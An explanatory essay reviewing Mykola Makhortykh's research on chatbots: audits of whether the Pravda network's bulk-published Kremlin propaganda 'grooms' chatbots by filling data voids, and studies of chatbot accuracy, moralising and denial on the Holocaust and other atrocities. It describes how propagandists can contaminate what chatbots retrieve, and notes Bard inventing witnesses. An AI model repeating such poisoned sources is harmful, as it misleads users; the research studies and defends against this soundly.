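On 22 April 2025 the team gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from both Manchester and Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered broad claims that major media had debunked. The last five closely followed Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as details about laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The team ran four instances of each chatbot in each location and collected 416 answers.

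Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim. About two-thirds of the other 30 that cited Pravda warned that the claims were unverified or connected them to disinformation, and the rest presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Of the 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the team's own obscure prompts, and none from the broad prompts. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had succeeded, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompt.

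The chatbots differed widely from these averages. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so nearly a third of its answers must have contained one. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, and gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported them.

Gemini was also the least consistent chatbot, with an average Hamming loss of 0.17 for supporting false claims, against 0.03 to 0.04 for the others. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the drop from 2023 may reflect better models, but note that the questions differed. The scoring also differed, since the 0.53 from 2023 was for the worst pair on a four-way code, while these are averages on a yes-or-no code. Two instances will rarely differ when nearly every answer gets the same code.

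### Who fills the void?

The concentration of links on obscure prompts is consistent with the data-void explanation, but also with propagandists filling those voids. Pravda pages may have no competition on an obscure subject, whereas on a well-known one they compete with Reuters, the BBC and Wikipedia, and a search engine has good reason to rank them low. Grooming that works through search would therefore succeed mainly on obscure subjects, which is where the study found most of the links.

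Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void artificially and that a campaign could target particular voids. They think this unlikely here because Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while a network targeting voids would concentrate on niche stories. This is a fair argument against precise targeting, but it is weaker against NewsGuard's allegation of flooding, because if a network publishes millions of articles, some will end up in many voids even if it targets none.

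Checking citations also tests only one of the two ways grooming could work, because a model that had absorbed a false claim in training could repeat it without citing anything. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link, and the study cannot trace where they came from. The researchers think hallucination, where a model makes something up, is unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims, though shared training material would also produce that pattern.

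They call the study preliminary and warn against generalising from so few claims, models and answers. The 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, so the results depend heavily on which obscure stories the team chose. A stronger test would compare obscure subjects that Pravda covers with equally obscure ones it does not cover, or ask the same question before and after the network publishes on the subject.

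The study shows that NewsGuard's 33% is a poor guide to what ordinary users see, but it doesn't rule out that the network has some effect. Makhortykh's later work is less sceptical. The literature review in *SWARM* treats it as established that pro-Kremlin operations have exploited data voids and that grooming campaigns contaminate what chatbots learn and retrieve. However, *SWARM* has eleven authors and tests neither claim, so it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

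### Other counts of Russian sources

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reported a higher figure. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) analysed 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages and found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of them. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion.

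This hardly contradicts the 8% in Makhortykh's study, because ISD counted a much wider group of sources, including state broadcasters and sites linked to Russian intelligence. Only two links in its sample led to the Pravda network. ISD also counted citations without measuring whether the answer accepted the source's claim, and a chatbot may properly cite a Russian ministry to report what Russia says. Still, users did not have to look for such sources to get them, since the rate was 11% even for neutral questions. ISD concludes that limited access to data makes it impossible to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

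Newer models still have this weakness. In July 2026 Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers were still finding such citations. In October the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates websites' disinformation risk, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The researchers asked only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claim. In those answers, Claude presented the claim as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%, or in roughly a fifth and a third of all 128 answers.

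One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

GDI's figures support Makhortykh's view of where chatbots are vulnerable, and they suggest that the 5% from April 2025 would have been much higher if all the questions had been obscure. They don't show how much worse chatbots do on voids than on other subjects, because GDI tested only voids. GDI also describes voids as blind spots that adversaries can create, so it does not treat voids and manipulation as rival explanations.

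### What Makhortykh recommends

In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh and colleagues ask companies to apply their safeguards consistently and suggest reducing randomness on sensitive subjects. Users who ask the same question would then be more likely to get the same answer, but it could still be false. Kamińska and Klynina switched off the randomness in their four models and got the same scores in all five runs, but Gemma's results still varied with the style of the prompt. On whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it gave the documented position 35% after a detailed Russian prompt and 75% after a casual one.

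Makhortykh and his co-authors also want companies to give auditors better access and to publish aggregated data on what people ask chatbots, as Google Trends does for searches. Publishing this data may be the most useful of their proposals, because the dispute over grooming depends partly on how often real users ask obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues believe this is rare, but neither they nor NewsGuard had data on it.

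They propose that search engines show warning banners for data voids and pass the warnings on to chatbots. They also call for search companies to work with news organisations to fill voids in advance, and for more support for journalism and academic research. These measures would help most on subjects people predictably ask about. Newsrooms cannot prepare corrections for every false claim, such as a report that a village has been captured, so the warnings would have to cover the rest.

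ISD prefers that companies block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but the sample is too small to be conclusive. *SWARM* points to a likely reason, which is that much of the supporting material is on sites that no blocklist includes.

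In their paper, Makhortykh and Alyukov also warn against exaggerating the threat. They argue that Kremlin campaigners inflate their own influence to justify their budgets, and that panic about disinformation can lower trust in reliable media and increase support for repressive policies. They want schools and others who teach media literacy to explain that chatbots answer from probabilities and to show people how to check answers, so that people don't simply learn to distrust everything.

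## What does he say about AI and the memory of the Holocaust and other atrocities?

Makhortykh's Landecker project, which began in 2022, is about the algorithms that research institutions and online platforms use to store, retrieve and filter material on the Holocaust. The Alfred Landecker Foundation describes systems from archive catalogues to search engines, and asks what they offer to Holocaust memory and how they threaten the availability and integrity of the material. It does not mention systems that write new text, such as the chatbots he began to study in 2023.

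The University of Bern also lists two related projects. The first (2024–2026) used experts and crowdsourced testers to look for antisemitism in language models through red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. The second, "Do synthetic histories matter?" (2026–2027), is about whether seeing AI-made historical content changes people's attitudes towards history, which his audits cannot show.

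### Seventy-four questions about wartime Ukraine

Makhortykh's most detailed test of chatbots on history is *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026). It appeared in April 2026, but the team collected the answers in September 2023, from chatbots that their makers have long since replaced. The title refers to memories of atrocities that stir strong emotions and that politicians often exploit. Ukraine has many such memories. The Kremlin, for example, uses the wartime collaboration of some Ukrainians with the Nazis to demonise Ukrainians today.

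The team wrote 74 questions about crimes against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians during the Second World War. They asked how many people had died, who had killed them, and how guilty groups such as the OUN were. Makhortykh had covered the OUN's part in the L'viv pogrom in his thesis. Western and Ukrainian experts provided the baselines. The researchers put each question once to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with a new chat each time, and collected 666 answers.

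Even the most accurate combinations of chatbot and language, led by Bard in English and Ukrainian, fully matched the baseline only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian did so around 30% of the time or less. ChatGPT's accuracy varied less between languages.

These figures leave out answers that were partly correct. In September 1941 the Germans murdered about 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv. When asked how many were killed, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The team coded this answer as partly correct because the range includes the established figure but could lead a reader to believe that almost twice as many people died there that month. ChatGPT gave more partly correct answers than completely wrong ones.

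The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where Bard and ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time in English. They were usually accurate on Babyn Yar too, but did worse on the L'viv pogrom and on a massacre in the small town of Liubar. They did worst on crimes against Ukrainians, where none of ChatGPT's answers in Ukrainian fully matched the baseline.

Chatbots also added false details. Bard did so in response to more than half of its prompts, with errors ranging from wrong dates to quotations from witnesses who never existed. In Ukrainian, Bard wrote that Stepan Bandera had personally rejected Nazi ideas, and that the L'viv pogrom was the only time Ukrainians took part in killing Jews. Both false claims make Ukrainian nationalists look better, so Bard's errors did not all match the Kremlin's narrative.

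### Uneven moral lessons

Makhortykh and his co-authors also counted moralising statements, which included negative words such as "horrific", stock phrases such as "dark chapter in history", and reminders that people must remember an event. ChatGPT moralised in more than half of its English and Russian answers, and Bing Chat in 20–25%. Both ran on versions of GPT, so the difference must come from the version or from what each company added to it.

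Makhortykh and colleagues give two reasons why models moralise. The training data include journalism and teaching materials that use moral language. Developers then train the models further for safety and alignment (making models behave as intended), which can teach them to condemn certain views or stress socially desirable ones. The researchers take both reasons from other work and did not test them.

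They object to moralising mainly because it presents a chatbot as a moral authority, which it is not. Uneven moralising also ranks some victims above others. Bard added moral statements to more than 80% of its English answers about specific massacres of Poles, but did so only about a quarter as often in Russian. Bing Chat moralised in over 60% of its Ukrainian answers about crimes against Ukrainians and in none of its English ones. The researchers also object when a model attaches the same abstract lesson to very different atrocities, because that erases the differences between them.

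The moralising category is broad, though, and would include both a historian who called the Babyn Yar massacre "brutal" and a chatbot that ends its answer with a paragraph on tolerance. The chatbot example is much closer to what worries the researchers, but the percentages don't separate the two.

The team asked each chatbot each question only once per language, and they acknowledge that they did not account for random variation in the answers. This matters for claims about consistency, since *Stochastic lies* showed how much a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary. If Bing Chat condemns a massacre in Ukrainian and not in English, the language may be the cause, but a second English attempt might have included the condemnation.

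Averages over all 74 questions are steadier, because random differences partly cancel out. A gap between 50% and 30% is probably too large to be chance alone. The results for single topics are less reliable, because the team split the questions into at least five groups, with an average of about 15 or fewer questions in each. The most striking figures (0% and 100%) come from these groups. One run shows that the answers were uneven in September 2023, but not how much of that unevenness a user would have seen again the next day.

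### Do language models go along with denial?

Roberto Ulloa led a later study, *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), with Makhortykh and three specialists in genocide and its memory. They tested how models respond to common claims made by atrocity deniers. The title adapts the memory scholar Alison Landsberg's term "prosthetic memory", which means a memory of events that someone did not live through but came to feel as personal, for instance through a film or museum. The researchers use "prosthetic denial" to mean AI erasing or distorting the memory of an atrocity.

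They wrote nine yes-or-no questions on each of four atrocities, such as whether Jews invented the Holocaust for financial and political profit. On 11 November 2024 they put them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in English and one other language. Each model had to answer yes or no and justify its answer. Two of the Khmer questions came in two versions, one with the standard word for "Vietnamese" and one with a derogatory word, which brought the total to 370 prompts.

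| Atrocity | Languages | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Holodomor | English, Ukrainian | 2 of 90 |
| Holocaust | English, German | 5 of 90 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | English, French | 10 of 90 |
| Cambodian genocide | English, Khmer | 20 of 100 |

The models gave 37 wrong answers (10%). When the team repeated the test on 3 March 2025, 96.2% of the yes-or-no answers were the same, so randomness had little effect on the overall result.

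Almost half of the errors were in Khmer, in which 18 of 55 answers were wrong, compared with 2 of 45 for the English questions about Cambodia. Llama blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide that the Khmer Rouge had committed. Mixtral could barely handle the language, and one of its answers was simply "Angkor Wat". Ulloa and colleagues connect these failures to the small amount of Khmer online, about 0.12% of web content. Ukrainian makes up only 0.44%, yet the models did about as well in it as in English, so the amount of text cannot fully explain the errors. Political disputes over Cambodia's past may also have contributed, since several answers repeated Cambodian nationalist stories about Vietnam.

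Many of the other errors were not denial. Eight of the ten wrong answers on Rwanda concerned whether a tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora, an organiser of the genocide, of conspiracy. It convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy, and the researchers call this "something of a trick question". In German, Mixtral and Llama answered that "genocide" was not an accurate word for the killing of Jews in 1930–1950. Mixtral's justification was based on German usage, in which many consider the word too weak for the Holocaust, and Llama's was based on the dates.

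The printed baseline answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia is also "No", although the researchers note elsewhere that a tribunal found that they did. This may be a misprint, because the team marked only two English answers on Cambodia as wrong, and most of the models' answers probably matched the verdict.

The 10% could be too high, but it could also be too low, because the researchers read the justifications only for wrong answers. They would have missed a correct "no" followed by a misleading explanation.

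The low error rates for the Holocaust and the Holodomor may not be a large improvement on the 50% accuracy of 2023, because the two studies set different tasks. Rejecting a famous lie is easier than saying who carried out a massacre in Liubar. Putting the 74 questions to current models would give a fairer comparison. *Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries, which could allow broader tests.

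### Distortion without a distorter

Makhortykh has also presented his views outside academia. In May 2024 he gave a talk at re:publica, *Lest AI forgets* (Makhortykh, 2024), on how models could be taught to remember genocides. The same year UNESCO published *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), which it had commissioned with the World Jewish Congress. According to the credits, Makhortykh drafted the paper, Heather Mann coordinated it, and two others supervised it.

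The UNESCO paper lists five main concerns. AI can invent facts, people can use it to fake evidence, and extremists can manipulate it to spread hate speech. Biased data can lead it to promote denial, and it can reduce the Holocaust to a few famous places, as Makhortykh had found in image search. ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", a campaign of mass drownings that never took place, apparently modelled on the real mass shootings known as the "Holocaust by bullets". Bard described the Liubar massacre with details from Babyn Yar.

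Makhortykh also warns of the "liar's dividend". Once people know that AI can fake a video, a Holocaust denier can dismiss a genuine recording of a survivor as fake.

After the paper came out, a journalist tried to get Google's chatbot to say something harmful about the Holocaust. In The Forward's *Google is answering search queries with AI now*, the journalist reports that the chatbot kept correcting false premises. Only after a long time did it make a mistake, offering Primo Levi, a Jewish survivor, as an example of a non-Jewish writer on the Holocaust. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that safeguards against denial already worked fairly well. The journalist thought the chatbot's reliance on a few vetted sources made its answers too general, which supports Makhortykh's concern about oversimplification.

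He returned to the subject in an essay published in German as *Das mnemonische Paradoxon* in the September–October 2026 issue of the newspaper *Politik & Kultur*. In the English version, *The Mnemonic Paradox*, he argues that there has never been more good information about genocides, but memorial institutions find it harder to get this information to people. They compete for attention with sites that are better at search optimisation, and now with chatbots, which answer directly and give users little reason to visit a museum's website.

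The essay includes figures from a 2025 survey he conducted with Victoria Vziatysheva. Of about 1,000 respondents in each country, 18.6% in the United States and 12.7% in Germany said they had used chatbots to get information about the Holocaust. The figures don't show how often they did so or whether they checked the answers elsewhere.

He and Elizaveta Kuznetsova also coined the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for cases where a chatbot misrepresents the Holocaust in reply to an ordinary question because of how generative AI works, for instance because it hallucinates. The usual definition, which the UNESCO paper also gives, limits distortion to intentional efforts to excuse or minimise the Holocaust, but Makhortykh's term does not require intent. Blocking malicious users will not help if the person asking is a pupil doing homework, so the developer has to change the system.

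The term is useful for that reason, but it covers errors as different as a wrong date and an invented witness. It is also unclear how common the serious cases are today. Makhortykh writes that chatbots' answers about genocides are "often far from accurate", and the data from 2023 support this. His 2024 test with Ulloa supports it for Khmer, but much less for the Holocaust.

### Talking to a dead survivor

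Makhortykh does not want memorial institutions to avoid AI. In the UNESCO paper, he describes how the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on about 17.5 million people, have used AI to index prisoner lists. He also sees promise in chatbots that teach from reliable material and in more responsive avatars of survivors.

Simple avatars already exist. In the Shoah Foundation's Dimensions in Testimony, a visitor asks a question and the software plays the closest matching clip from a long interview with a survivor. A generative version could compose new answers and deliver them in the survivor's synthetic voice. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) considers whether this would be acceptable. Atay Kozlovski is an ethicist at the University of Zurich. In Jewish folklore, a dybbuk is a spirit that speaks through someone else's body, and a golem is a clay figure that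 may escape its maker's control.

They apply a test by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who call such recreations "digital duplicates". A duplicate is permissible under five conditions:

- The situation does not require the real person.
- The person has given informed consent.
- The duplicate has at least some positive value.
- Users know what they are dealing with.
- Its makers have taken appropriate steps against harm.

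Kozlovski and Makhortykh think survivor duplicates can meet the conditions on presence, value and transparency, but that the conditions on consent and harm are very hard to meet. Nobody can predict what a generative duplicate will say, so it is unclear what a survivor would be agreeing to.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh's main example is Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's medical experiments in Auschwitz and later publicly forgave the Nazis. She recorded answers for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019. A generative duplicate that stressed her anger would misrepresent her, but one that spoke only of forgiveness would turn her into a caricature. If someone asked the duplicate about Russia's war against Ukraine, it would have to invent an answer for her. They suggest that it could speak as "I" only when quoting her testimony and add a disclaimer to everything else. They concede that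 many such safeguards would make the conversation less immersive, and immersion is the reason for building a duplicate.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh's argument about presence is the weakest. They say that whether a duplicate may replace a survivor is becoming a theoretical question, because soon no survivors will be left. But a museum will still have the recordings, so a duplicate has to be better than those. In their argument from value, they point out that generative AI could give a voice to older survivors such as Primo Levi, who left rich writings but died before the current projects began. The difficulty here is that these survivors can no longer consent.

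They reach no final verdict but recommend that Holocaust institutions experiment with prototypes themselves, because the institutions are better placed than technology companies to notice the ethical problems.

### Refusal and the "North Star"

*High-Risk Memories?* ends with two proposals for chatbots. The first is that they should refuse to answer when they lack the information to answer properly. This could prevent inventions such as Bard's false witnesses, but only if a model can detect when it lacks information, and Bard's answers showed no sign of uncertainty about the witnesses it invented. Existing refusals also did not match gaps in the chatbots' information. According to the UNESCO paper, Bard declined to answer 1% of the 74 questions in English and more than 30% of the same questions in Russian.

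Refusal would also do some harm to the memories that Makhortykh most wants to protect. Chatbots have the least information about places like Liubar, so they would refuse questions about those places most often and continue to answer questions about Auschwitz. Users would see fewer falsehoods, but the famous sites would dominate even more. A refusal that directed the user to an archive or a memorial would reduce this problem.

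The second proposal is a standard for how AI should frame answers about atrocities, so that it does not moralise at random. Makhortykh and Sydorova think people first need to agree on how AI should handle this history, and they call that shared aim a "North Star". They published the idea as a deliberately provocative essay in Digital Memory Dialogues, a series from the Landecker Digital Memory Lab at the University of Sussex. The lab had announced them as visiting researchers in a 2024 interview, *AI and the Future of Holocaust Memory*.

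The University of Sussex summarises the four responses published in the series in *Digital Memory Dialogues II live online discussion* (2026), its announcement of the closing debate on 12 February 2026. The film director Evgeny Kalachikhin accepted the task and proposed three commitments for "Holocaust-sensitive AI". Yael Richler-Friedman of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, considered what authenticity means when a machine creates historical content. Kozlovski asked whether particular models could help survivors keep control of their stories, or would let others use their voices.

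Todd Presner and colleagues at UCLA were the most sceptical. They analysed the output of language models and concluded that it can only approximate authenticity, producing what they call a "Holocaust vibe". The idea is also the subject of a chapter, "The Dangers of Holocaust Vibe", in Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*. If Presner and colleagues are right, a standard could make chatbots more accurate and even-handed, but the chatbots' accounts would still only sound like testimony.

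The organisers asked whether a North Star can be found and whether anyone should look for one. Makhortykh's own work gives a reason to hesitate, because he objects when chatbots apply one moral formula, usually a Western one, to every atrocity, and a single standard could have the same effect. Agreeing on rules for facts and sources, such as never inventing a witness and always separating testimony from generated text, would avoid most of that risk. Agreeing on which moral lessons a chatbot should draw would be much harder, especially for events as contested as the L'viv pogrom.
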